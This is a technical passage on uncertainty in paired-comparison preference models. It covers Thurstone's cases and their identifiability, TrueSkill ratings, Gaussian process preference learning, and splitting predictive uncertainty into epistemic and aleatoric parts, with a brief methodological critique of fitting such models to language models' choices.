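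Maximum-likelihood fitting doesn't turn the spreads into error bars, even when it estimates them along with the means. It finds the means and spreads that make the observed answers most probable. Copying every answer in the data set 100 times would leave these estimates unchanged, whereas error bars would shrink. Small samples can even make the spreads too small. After three wins out of three, narrower spreads fit better for the same reason that larger utility gaps do in the Bradley–Terry model, but an error bar should be wide after only three comparisons. The same distinction between spreads and error bars applies to reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response.

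Analysts therefore have to work out the error separately, which has been difficult even for Case V, the simplest case. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* reports that confidence intervals for Case V had been so hard to obtain that some researchers gave up on the method, and it uses simulations to study the error. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (Wang, Pan and Yan, 2025) derives the distribution of the estimates for models with many options. It keeps the judgment noise fixed at 1, while the error in the estimates shrinks as each option is compared more often.

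### Whether comparisons can determine the spreads

Comparisons reveal the spreads only through their effect on the preference probabilities, and when two options have the same mean, the formula gives 50% whatever their spreads are. A tie between two options that everyone judges to be almost identical therefore looks the same as a tie between two that provoke widely varying reactions.

Case III has a mean and a spread for each of *n* options. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so 2*n* − 2 unknowns remain. The data supply one probability, and so one equation, for each pair of options.

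| Options | Free means and spreads | Pairwise probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 | 45 |

Three options are too few to determine the spreads from pairwise choices. Suppose that A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and that all the spreads are 1. People then choose A over B and B over C 76% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. Means of 3.16, 1.82 and 0 with spreads of 1, 1.62 and 2 give the same three probabilities. C is as variable as A in the first description and twice as variable in the second, but no amount of data on these pairs could show which is right.

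Thurstone gave four options as the minimum for Case IV, which has the same unknowns as Case III, because four options give six equations for six unknowns. But the equations may barely differ from one another, as the following two sets of values for four options illustrate.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means, first set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Spreads, first set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
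| Means, second set | 0 | 0.78 | 1.78 | 2.97 |
| Spreads, second set | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

Both sets predict that the higher option wins about 76% of the time against its neighbour, 92% against the option two places away and 98% when the highest option is compared with the lowest. None of the six predictions differs by more than 0.3 percentage points between the sets, so telling the sets apart would take tens of thousands of comparisons of every pair. The spreads in the second set rise steadily along the scale, but its upper options are also further apart, which almost exactly cancels the effect.

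We learn especially little about spreads from pairs with similar means. Suppose we know the gap between two means and that one spread is 1, and we want to know whether the other is 1 or 2. If the gap is 0.2, the option with the higher mean would win 55.6% of comparisons with a spread of 1 and 53.6% with a spread of 2, and separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 2,300 comparisons. If the gap is 2, the rates are 92% and 81%, and about 50 comparisons are enough. Thurstone thought the spreads he estimated from the students' answers gave a fair idea of the order of magnitude, but he wrote that their probable errors were "undoubtedly large".

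All of this assumes that the options' fluctuations are uncorrelated. Without that assumption, even unlimited data can't determine the individual spreads. *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a 2012 review, illustrates this with two models of three options, drawing on a result by the psychometrician Rung-Ching Tsai. In the first, the options are independent and each has a variance of 1. In the second, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and the covariances are 0.125 between options 1 and 2, zero between 1 and 3, and 0.375 between 2 and 3. The variance of the difference between two options is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which is 2 for every pair in both models. If the means are also the same, both models give the same preference probabilities, even though option 2 has twice the variance of option 1 in the second model and the same variance in the first.

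In general, we can choose any number $d_i$ for each option, add $2d_i$ to its variance and add $d_i+d_j$ to its covariance with each other option *j*. The additions cancel in every difference, so the predictions don't change, provided that the result is still a possible set of variances and covariances. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, sorts models for ranking data into classes that are equivalent in this way, and identifies which models are in the same classes as Case III and Case V. A later paper, Tsai's *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment*, gives a similar analysis for experiments in which every respondent judges all the pairs.

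Such experiments provide more information because they show which answers tend to go together in the same person. They also require a change to the model, because a respondent whose value for each option stayed fixed while answering could never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, allow for such answers by adding a separate random error for each pair, as the psychometrician Yoshio Takane did in 1987. The model then represents differences between people separately from errors in individual comparisons.

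But the extra information doesn't determine the options' spreads. With *n* options and unrestricted correlations, the analyst has to impose *n* + 2 constraints before the fit has a unique solution. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández recommend setting every option's variance to 1 and estimating the correlations, because the results are easier to interpret. They also show how to convert the solution into others that fit equally well. In that model, equal spreads are a convention that the analyst can't test against the data. A claim from a Case III fit that one option has a larger spread than another depends on the assumption that the fluctuations are independent.

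### TrueSkill: adding a belief about each mean

A model needs a probability distribution over the means to represent the analyst's ignorance. For example, TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live, keeps this distribution separate from the noise in individual games. Players correspond to options, and game results to judgments.

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, give each player a fixed but unknown skill *s*. The system's belief about that skill is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In any one game, the player's performance varies around the skill with variance β², and the player with the better performance wins. If the skills were known, the chance that player 1 wins would be $\Phi\big((s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2\beta^2}\big)$, which is Thurstone's Case V. Averaging over the beliefs about both skills gives

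$$P(1\text{ beats }2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

The formula has the same form as Thurstone's, but σ means something different in each. Thurstone's σ is the variability of judgments, which TrueSkill calls β. TrueSkill's σ is uncertainty about a mean and has no counterpart in Thurstone's equation. In its explanation of TrueSkill, Microsoft Research describes $2\beta^2$ as the uncertainty due to varying performance and $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$ as the uncertainty about the players' true skills.

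On Xbox Live, a new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. The next table shows predictions for two players with the same σ.

| σ for each player | Win probability when μ differs by 5 | Win probability when μ is equal | Central 95% range for the true win probability when μ is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.33 | 64.8% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 79.5% | 50% | 32% to 68% |
| 0 | 80.2% | 50% | exactly 50% |

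When the means differ by 5, reducing σ from 8.33 to 1 raises the prediction by almost 15 percentage points, and reducing it to 0 adds less than one more. The prediction stops at 80% because the better player sometimes plays worse than the opponent, even when both skills are known exactly. When the means are equal, the prediction is 50% in every row, whether the players are newcomers who could turn out to be badly mismatched (first row) or are known to have equal skill (last row).

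TrueSkill uses this difference when it arranges games. Herbrich and colleagues score a possible match by its chance of ending in a draw, relative to the highest chance any match could have:

$$q=\sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{2\beta^2+\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2(2\beta^2+\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right).$$

Two newcomers with equal means get a score of 0.45, and two players with equal means and σ = 1 get 0.97, although the predicted win probability is 50% in both matches. The leaderboards also use σ. They rank players by μ − 3σ, so a newcomer starts at zero and can't reach the top after a few lucky wins.

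### How an update shrinks σ and leaves β alone

After each game, TrueSkill applies Bayes' rule and replaces the resulting belief with the closest normal distribution. For a game between two players that can't end in a draw, let $c^2=2\beta^2+\sigma_w^2+\sigma_l^2$ and $t=(\mu_w-\mu_l)/c$, where *w* is the winner and *l* the loser. The winner's mean and variance become

$$\mu_w+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v,\qquad \sigma_w^2\left(1-\frac{\sigma_w^2}{c^2}\,v(v+t)\right),\qquad\text{with } v=\frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}.$$

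The loser's mean falls by $\sigma_l^2v/c$, and its variance shrinks by the corresponding factor. If the predicted probability of the win was almost 1, *v* is close to zero and the update changes very little.

When one newcomer beats another, the winner's mean rises from 25 to 29.2, the loser's falls from 25 to 20.8, and σ falls from 8.33 to 7.19 for both. If a newcomer instead beats an established player with the same mean but σ = 1, the newcomer's mean rises by 5.4 and the established player's falls by 0.08. The newcomer's σ drops to about 6.3, while the established player's hardly changes. β stays at 4.17 in both games because it is a model setting that the update doesn't change.

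An example from Microsoft Research shows that σ measures how tightly the results bound a player's skill. After a game among eight newcomers, σ falls to 5.7 for the winner and to 4.9 for the player who came fourth. Three players beat the fourth-placed player and four lost to them, so the result helps bound that player's skill from above and below. It puts no upper bound on the winner's skill, because nobody beat them.

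TrueSkill also adds a little to each player's variance before every game, because skills can change. This keeps σ from falling to zero, so some epistemic uncertainty remains even in a long-running system.

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with the Elo system on results from a test version of the game Halo 2. In one-on-one games, Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%. They warned that such error rates are hard to interpret, because even someone who knew the players' skills perfectly would be wrong half the time if the players were evenly matched. They therefore took the fifth of the games that each system rated closest and tested the other system's predictions on them. Elo was wrong in 40.6% of the games that TrueSkill rated closest, while TrueSkill was wrong in 30.8% of those that Elo rated closest. Many of the games that Elo rated as close were therefore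 fairly predictable. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of tracking σ, because the two systems also differ in how they update their ratings.

TrueSkill separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly only if β is right. The designers choose one β for everyone, so the system can't represent one player as more erratic than another. Herbrich and colleagues observed that players' skills fall within a narrow range in games with a lot of luck, such as UNO, as one would expect when the unit of skill is tied to the noise. TrueSkill also keeps a separate skill distribution for each player, so it has no specific information about someone who hasn't played. When options have known features, a Gaussian process can use existing comparisons to estimate similar options that nobody has compared.

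### Spreads fitted to language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of Case III to 23 language models' choices among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They typically asked each question ten times, presented each pair in both orders and estimated a mean and a variance for every outcome. If the independence assumption holds, the variance can describe how inconsistent a model's choices about an outcome are across repeated answers and question orders. It doesn't measure the researchers' uncertainty about the mean or show that the model is unsure how much it values the outcome. Some even splits also occur without fluctuating values. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first, which gives 50% when averaged over both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this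 as indifference. After an initial random round, their procedure also favours pairs with similar fitted means, which provide little information about variances. They judged the fit by how often it predicted the preferred outcome, which depends only on the order of the means, and their robustness checks also compared only means. The variances therefore have much less support than the means. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same kind of fit and accuracy measure for 144 scenarios, with ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs.

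## Gaussian process models: uncertainty about the utility function

When options have known features, such as the temperature of a room or the sugar content of a drink, the analyst can treat utility as a function of those features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such functions, in which the utilities of any finite set of options are jointly normal. Its spread represents epistemic uncertainty about the utility function, and a separate noise term represents the variation in people's judgments.

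### The model step by step

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the model that later work builds on. Write $f(x)$ for the utility of an option with features $x$. Before any comparisons, every utility has a mean of zero, and a function called a kernel gives the covariance between any two utilities. Their simplest kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{\ell}(x_\ell-x'_\ell)^2\Big),$$

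which equals 1 for options with identical features and falls towards 0 as the features move apart. The setting κ controls how fast it falls, and the distance $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ is the length scale. Take room temperatures with a length scale of 1 degree. The utilities of 20 and 21 degrees then have a correlation of 0.61, those of 20 and 22 degrees a correlation of 0.14, and those of 20 and 24 degrees almost none. The kernel doesn't favour any temperature over another. It only makes sudden jumps in utility between similar temperatures improbable.

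The next ingredient is judgment noise, which works as in Thurstone's Case V, with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ on each option's utility. For two options *u* and *v*, this gives the probit likelihood

$$P(u\succ v\mid f)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(u)-f(v)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one such factor for each comparison. If people reported utilities as numbers with normal errors, the posterior would also be normal, and a simple formula would give its mean and covariance. A choice between two options instead removes much of the probability from functions that give the rejected option a higher utility, so the posterior is lopsided rather than normal.

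Chu and Ghahramani therefore used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. They proved that finding the peak is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck at a lower peak. The approximate covariance matrix of the utilities is $(K^{-1}+\Lambda)^{-1}$, where *K* holds the prior covariances and Λ holds the curvature that the comparisons add. An answer that the fitted utilities predict with near certainty adds very little curvature, so it hardly reduces the variance. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options but depends little on the number of comparisons.

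They tested the model on five standard data sets in which every item has a numerical value. The item with the higher value won each comparison. After training on 100 to 1,000 pairs, the model picked the wrong winner in 12% to 18% of test pairs, significantly less often than a support vector machine (a standard classifier) on three of the five data sets. The comparisons had no judgment noise, and they scored the model only on whether it picked the right winner, so the results support its ability to learn a utility function but provide no evidence about its variances.

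### A kernel on pairs

Because the likelihood depends only on differences in utility, we can work with the differences directly. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, define $g(u,v)=f(u)-f(v)$. Differences between jointly normal variables are jointly normal, so *g* is a Gaussian process too, with pairs of options as its inputs. Its kernel follows from multiplying out the covariance:

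$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Cov}[g(u,v),g(u',v')]&=\mathrm{Cov}[f(u)-f(v),\,f(u')-f(v')]\\&=k(u,u')+k(v,v')-k(u,v')-k(v,u').\end{aligned}$$

The covariance between two pairs is high when their first options are alike and their second options are alike, and negative when the first option of each pair resembles the second option of the other.

In the room temperature example, suppose that the noise satisfies $\sqrt2\,\sigma=1$ and that someone chooses 24 degrees over 20. The predicted chance that they would make the same choice again rises from 50% to 73%. The predicted chance of choosing 23 over 21 rises to 64%, even though nobody has compared those temperatures, because the utility differences for the two pairs have a correlation of 0.64. The prediction for 30 over 28 stays at 50%, and the uncertainty about that utility difference remains large.

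The pair kernel also makes predictions consistent when the options change places. Setting $u'=v$ and $v'=u$ gives a covariance of $2k(u,v)-k(u,u)-k(v,v)$, which is minus the variance of $g(u,v)$. The two differences therefore have a correlation of −1, as they should, since $g(v,u)=-g(u,v)$. The normal curve satisfies $\Phi(-z)=1-\Phi(z)$, so

$$P(u\succ v)=1-P(v\succ u).$$

A general-purpose classifier that takes two options as input has no such guarantee. It could give tea a 70% chance of beating coffee and coffee a 60% chance of beating tea.

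However, because *g* is still a difference between utilities, it can't represent the cycles described earlier. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* proposes a more general kernel that can. Benavoli points out that a model that learns a function of two options without an underlying utility usually needs a lot of data to learn regularities such as transitivity, which a utility model has from the start.

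### Why two error bars are not enough

The variance of a difference depends on how the two utilities vary together:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(u)-f(v)]=\mathrm{Var}[f(u)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(v)]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(u),f(v)].$$

At a length scale of 1 degree, the utilities of 20 and 20.1 degrees each have a prior variance of 1, but their difference has a variance of only 0.01. Calculating that variance from two separate error bars, as if the utilities were independent, would give 2. The prior leaves the utility of each temperature very uncertain but makes it almost certain that the two are about equally good.

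Comparisons create such covariances even between options with nothing in common. Suppose two utilities start out independent, each with a variance of 1, and a very large number of comparisons then fixes the gap between them. Because comparisons contain no information about the sum, each utility keeps a variance of 0.5. The covariance is also 0.5, so the variance of the gap is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Adding the variances as if the utilities were independent would give 1, overstating the uncertainty about a pair that has been compared many times.

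### From a mean and a variance to a prediction

To predict an answer, first express the difference in units of the judgment noise, as $g=(f(u)-f(v))/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)$. Let *m* and *s*² be its posterior mean and variance. If μ and Σ denote the posterior means and covariances of the utilities, then

$$m=\frac{\mu_u-\mu_v}{\sqrt2\,\sigma},\qquad s^2=\frac{\Sigma_{uu}+\Sigma_{vv}-2\Sigma_{uv}}{2\sigma^2}.$$

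For a known value of *g*, the preference probability is Φ(*g*). This is the chance that *g* exceeds a standard normal variable ε, which plays the part of the judgment noise. When *g* is uncertain, the respondent still chooses *u* whenever *g* − ε is positive. If the posterior is normal, *g* − ε is normal with mean *m* and variance *s*² + 1, and therefore

$$P(u\succ v\mid\text{data})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right).$$

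The 1 under the square root is the judgment noise, which remains however many comparisons people make. The *s*² is the epistemic part, which suitable comparisons can reduce. TrueSkill's formula has the same structure but no covariance term.

Very different values of *m* and *s*² can produce the same prediction.

| *m* | *s*² | Predicted chance | Central 95% range for the preference probability | Prediction after one more answer for the first option |
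|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50% | under 0.01% to over 99.99% | 80% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 42% to 58% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 69% | 0.8% to over 99.99% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 69% | exactly 69% | 69% |

With *m* = 0 and *s*² = 4, almost any preference is possible, including a nearly unanimous one in either direction. With *s*² = 0.01, the preference is close to even, and one more answer would barely change the estimate. Asking the first question would therefore be far more informative than asking the second.

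The two predictions of 69% also have different origins. When *m* = 1 and *s*² = 3, the central estimate of the preference probability is 84%, but uncertainty about the utilities lowers the prediction to 69%. There is a 28% chance that the second option has the higher utility. When *m* = 0.5 and *s*² = 0, the first option certainly has the higher utility, but people choose the second 31% of the time because of judgment noise. Together, *m* and *s*² distinguish these cases, which the 69% figure alone can't do. Entropy can turn the difference into a measure of each kind of uncertainty.

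A large *s*² doesn't always mean that the preference probability is uncertain. With *m* = 5 and *s*² = 1, the 95% range for that probability runs from 99.9% to almost 100%, because Φ is nearly flat there. A reader therefore needs to consider both the variance of the utilities and the uncertainty about the answer.

### Errors from approximating the posterior

All of this depends on an accurate *s*², and the Laplace approximation's value can be badly wrong. This can be seen with a single answer, for which the exact posterior is easy to calculate.

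| Prior variance of *g* | Exact mean and variance | Exact prediction | Laplace mean and variance | Laplace prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 and 1.15 | 73% | 0.77 and 1.06 | 70% |
| 100 | 7.94 and 37.0 | 96% | 2.38 and 14.9 | 72% |

A prior variance of 100 amounts to assuming that most preferences are nearly unanimous. One answer then rules out most negative differences but leaves large positive ones plausible, so the exact posterior looks like the right half of a bell curve. The Laplace approximation uses only the peak, which lies near the left edge, and the curvature there, so it misses most of the long right tail. Using the exact mean and variance in the predictive formula would help but still give only 90%, because the formula assumes a normal posterior.

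Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the Gaussian process that allows lopsided distributions, and derived an efficient way to sample from it. Their first example compared the exact posterior with the Laplace approximation, using seven error-free comparisons and a wavy utility function with one input. Both methods used the same kernel settings, which the researchers had chosen to suit the Laplace approximation. At one input they examined closely, the Laplace approximation still heavily underestimated the posterior mean and the range of plausible values. When they added comparisons one at a time, the skewness of the differences reached −1.3. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0, and half a bell curve has a skewness of about 1 in absolute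 value.

They then used both posteriors in preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best option by repeatedly choosing comparisons. They tested each method on six standard functions with one to six inputs, starting from 10 random comparisons with a budget of 100, and repeated every experiment 20 times. The exact posterior led to better options on all six functions, whichever rule was used to choose the comparisons, and took less computing time. It also did better in a separate experiment with fixed kernel settings, where the methods differed only in the posterior. These results measure the quality of the search, so they support the exact posterior's variances only indirectly.

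The Laplace approximation has remained popular because it is simple. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) chose it over more sophisticated methods for that reason, and *DT-PBO* (2025) used it and left a comparison with alternatives to future work. One alternative is expectation propagation, which, like TrueSkill's updates, matches means and variances instead of the peak.

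### Errors from the kernel and its settings

Even an exact posterior depends on the assumptions in the kernel. Suppose nobody has compared any rooms, and the model has to predict a preference between one at 20 degrees and one at 22. With a length scale of 1 degree, *s*² is 1.73, and the preference probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%. With a length scale of 10 degrees, *s*² is 0.04 and the range is 35% to 65%. The second range is narrow only because the model assumes that utility changes slowly with temperature, but it could be mistaken for a well-supported finding of near-indifference.

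Missing features have a more extreme effect. If two rooms have the same temperature but one is next to a busy road, a kernel that uses only temperature treats them as the same option. The model then predicts exactly 50% with *s*² = 0, however many comparisons it is given. Cycles cause a related failure. In the earlier 90% cycle, more data would shrink *s*² around a mean of zero for every pair, so the model would become more certain of a wrong prediction. A small *s*² therefore means that the utilities are well determined if the model is right.

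Analysts usually choose the length scale and the noise level by maximising the evidence, the overall probability that the model gives to the observed answers. Chu and Ghahramani did this because averaging over all plausible settings would have taken too much computing time. But using a single best setting leaves out the uncertainty about the settings. If two equally plausible length scales lead to means of 0.5 and 1.5, each with an *s*² of 0.2, the full variance is 0.45, which is 0.2 plus the variance of 0.25 between the two means. Reporting 0.2 would understate the epistemic uncertainty by more than half. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) avoids this by sampling the utilities and the settings together.

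Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, comparisons can determine only the ratio between the kernel's amplitude (the typical size of the utilities) and the noise level σ. Chu and Ghahramani fixed the amplitude and estimated σ. Houlsby and colleagues set $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ to 1, and Benavoli and colleagues did the same and estimated the amplitude. Fixing either one is equivalent, provided the analyst estimates the other from the data.

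The ratio of amplitude to noise determines how much uncertainty counts as epistemic before people have answered any questions. When the amplitude is large compared with the noise, an untested pair probably has a lopsided preference that a few answers would reveal. When the amplitude is small, most answers are close to coin tosses, and little of the model's uncertainty is due to missing data. A small data set is often consistent with both a large and a small amplitude. If people prefer 21 degrees to 20 but also 21 to 22 and 23 to 22, their utility may rise and fall within a few degrees, or it may be almost flat with noisy answers. Repeating a comparison helps distinguish the two, because the utilities stay the same while the noise varies.

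Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, describe a similar ambiguity in perception experiments where participants spot which of two images is distorted. Early on, the model can't distinguish an obvious distortion from an almost invisible one that the participant guessed correctly. The researchers therefore add the outside knowledge that participants can do no better than chance when neither image is distorted. They enter a difference of zero for that case, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which confines the probability of a correct answer there to between 42% and 58% from the start.

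### Noise that varies between options

So far σ has been the same for every option. Heteroscedastic noise, whose size differs between options or pairs, turns the likelihood into a version of Thurstone's Case III:

$$P(u\succ v\mid f)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(u)-f(v)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(u)+\sigma^2(v)}}\right).$$

The model now contains two unknown functions, one for utility and one for noise. A utility gap of 0.5 with a combined noise of 1 gives the same 69% choice probability as a gap of 1 with a combined noise of 2. In *Anchor-Based Heteroscedastic Noise for Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2024) note that repeated numerical measurements at one point reveal the noise directly, whereas binary choices contain much less information. They therefore look for information about the noise elsewhere.

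Their method asks the user, before any comparisons, to list some "anchors", examples that the user expects to judge reliably. A chemist might list familiar small molecules. A kernel density estimate, which places a smooth bump on every anchor and averages the bumps, then gives a reliability score $\hat q(x)$ for each option, and the noise variance is

$$\sigma^2(x)=a\,e^{-\hat q(x)}.$$

In the experiments, *a* is 1, so the noise variance is close to 1 far from all anchors and 0.14 where the score is 2. If two options' utilities differ by 0.5, people would choose the better one 64% of the time in the first region and 83% in the second. The map stays fixed while the system collects comparisons. The search rules subtract a penalty for noise, so the system favours options that are promising and easy to judge.

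Sinaga and colleagues tested the method on three mathematical functions and on data about people's preferences for 100 kinds of sushi and 85 kinds of candy. They ran each method 30 times in the main experiments. The anchors were 13 representative types of sushi and 12 chocolate-based candies. The main measure was the utility of the option found minus ten times its estimated noise. The noise-aware rules did better on this measure for sushi and for two of the three functions, and usually selected less noisy pairs. On utility alone, they were competitive with ordinary methods. On the third function, which has six inputs, only one of the noise-aware rules remained clearly competitive. This would be expected, because the density estimate gets worse as the number of features grows.

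The main measure favors the method because it uses the same noise map as the search rules. The experiments show that the rules can act on a noise map, but don't test whether people answer more consistently near the anchors. If a user is wrong about where they are reliable, the comparisons won't correct the map.

Sinaga and colleagues call the uncertainty in the map aleatoric in most of the paper, but one heading refers to the user's epistemic uncertainty. Both terms make sense. A chemist who hesitates over an unfamiliar molecule has epistemic uncertainty, because studying the molecule could reduce it. For a model that predicts the chemist's present answers, the resulting inconsistency is aleatoric noise, because further comparisons would only measure it more precisely.

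### Does stated confidence measure noise or closeness?

Another way to estimate the noise is to ask people how sure they are after each comparison. Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) did this in *Towards Uncertainty Unification* for robots that learn from human preferences. Users report one of four levels, from "very confident" to "very uncertain". Each level sets the size of the noise in the probit likelihood, which is largest for "very uncertain". Peng and colleagues chose the four sizes so that, after a single comparison, the estimated utility gap would be at its maximum, two-thirds of the maximum, one-third of the maximum or almost zero.

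People use such words differently, so the method includes a calibration stage. The user sees pairs of options with made-up utilities, imagines that these utilities are their own, and reports how confident they would be in each choice. The average utility gap at each confidence level then determines that user's noise sizes. In three simulated tasks, the method predicted preferences significantly more accurately than three alternatives. Tests that removed individual components supported both the confidence model and a further adjustment to the variances.

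That adjustment divides the posterior standard deviation of each utility by a factor that is larger near options the user has compared, especially if the user was confident. The factors depend on weights that the researchers set by trial and error, so the result is no longer a posterior variance from Bayes' rule. The adjustment can also distort the uncertainty about differences between utilities. In the earlier example, where the gap between two utilities was known exactly, both variances and the covariance were 0.5. If the factors are 2 for one option and 1 for the other, the variance of the gap rises from 0 to 0.125, although the adjustment should reduce uncertainty.

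In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar confidence model to the vibrations of an Xbox controller. Thirteen participants each made 40 comparisons between vibrations that differed in four features, including intensity and rhythm, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The noise size was 9.0 for a rating of 1, 1.7 for a rating of 3 and 0.01 for a rating of 5. Under the model, ignoring a small extra noise term, a participant with a utility gap of 1 between two vibrations would choose the better one 54%, 72% and essentially 100% of the time at these ratings.

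Each participant then made four more comparisons, and the model predicted 92.3% of the choices correctly. When participants tuned their own favourite vibration by hand, the model ranked it above 81% of all possible settings on average. Forty comparisons therefore seem enough to learn the main features of a person's taste. But most of the test pairs, such as the best and worst vibrations, had a clear predicted winner, so we can learn little from the result about predictions near 50%. The study also had no group whose model ignored the confidence ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

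Both studies treat low confidence as noise, but a person can also feel unsure because two options are almost equally good. Peng and colleagues write that confidence levels reflect how similar the options seem. In their opening example, a robot carrying coffee could spill it on a keyboard or on headphones, and the user hesitates because both are valuable. Zhang and colleagues also tested their system on a simulated user who always chose the better option and reported a confidence proportional to the utility gap. This user made no errors, so the ratings reflected only how close the options were in utility, but the model treated low ratings as noise.

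How we interpret the rating strongly affects *s*². Suppose a pair starts at *m* = 0 and *s*² = 4, and the user chooses the first option with a confidence of 1. If the rating means a noise size of 9, the answer gives almost no evidence, and the posterior has *m* = 0.35 and *s*² = 3.88. If it means that the options are about equal, we can enter a gap of zero with the standard deviation of 0.1 that Wu and colleagues used for a known tie. The posterior then has *m* ≈ 0 and *s*² = 0.01. Both interpretations lead to a prediction close to 50%, but the preference is still almost unknown under the first and is a well-established tie under the second.

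The interpretations also differ for confident answers. A noise size of 0.01 makes it practically certain that the chosen option has the higher utility, but doesn't imply that the gap is large. If confidence measures the strength of a preference, the model discards that information. Wu and colleagues instead treat ratings as evidence about the size of the gap. They give the ratings their own likelihood and combine it with the likelihood of the choices. The ratings improved the model's fit in a study of how rough surfaces feel, and improved preference learning in a study of robot gaits.

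Repeating the same comparison can't show which interpretation is right, because a small gap with little noise and a large gap with a lot of noise both produce split answers. Comparing each vibration with a third one can help. If the two vibrations are nearly equal and easy to judge, both should almost always beat one that is clearly unpleasant. If the user is unsure because one of the two is hard to judge, that vibration's results against the unpleasant one should also move towards 50%. Zhang and colleagues' test round wasn't suited to checking this because it had only four comparisons per person and the average confidence was 4.38 out of 5.

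## Splitting a prediction's uncertainty into two parts

The posterior for each pair is a distribution, and anyone working with thousands of pairs will want to reduce it to a couple of numbers. Researchers usually do this by splitting the total uncertainty about the next answer into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. They measure the total by the answer's variance or entropy, and each measure has its own split.

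### The split by variance

Let *Y* be 1 if the respondent chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. If we knew the preference probability *p*, the variance of *Y* would be *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an even preference and 0 for a unanimous one. When *p* is uncertain, the predicted chance is its mean, $\bar p$, and the total variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Adding and subtracting the mean of *p*² separates the total into two terms:

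$$\bar p-\bar p^2=\underbrace{\big(E[p^2]-\bar p^2\big)}_{\mathrm{Var}(p)}+\underbrace{\big(\bar p-E[p^2]\big)}_{E[p(1-p)]}.$$

The first term is the epistemic part, which shrinks to zero as comparisons establish the value of *p*. The second is the aleatoric part, which is the variance of the answer for a given *p*, averaged over the values *p* might have. The split for the two pairs from the start, both with predictions of 50%, is as follows.

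| | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never compared, Beta(1,1) | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Split 500 to 500, Beta(501,501) | 0.25 | 0.00025 | 0.24975 |

For any Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, the epistemic share of the total variance is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is a third for the first pair and 0.1% for the second. With a uniform prior, the share after *n* answers is 1/(*n* + 3), regardless of what the answers were.

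### The split by entropy

Entropy measures the unpredictability of an answer in bits:

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, 0.47 bits when *p* is 0.9 and 0 when the answer is certain. The total uncertainty is now the entropy of the prediction, $h(\bar p)$. Write θ for the model's unknown parameters, such as the utilities. If we learned θ, we would know *p*, and the entropy would change from $h(\bar p)$ to $h(p)$. The average fall is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, so

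$$h(\bar p)=I(Y;\theta)+E[h(p)].$$

The mutual information is the epistemic part and the expected entropy is the aleatoric part. Mutual information can't be negative because entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average probability is at least the average of the entropies. It is also symmetric, so it equals the average amount we would learn about θ from the answer, which is why researchers use it to choose questions.

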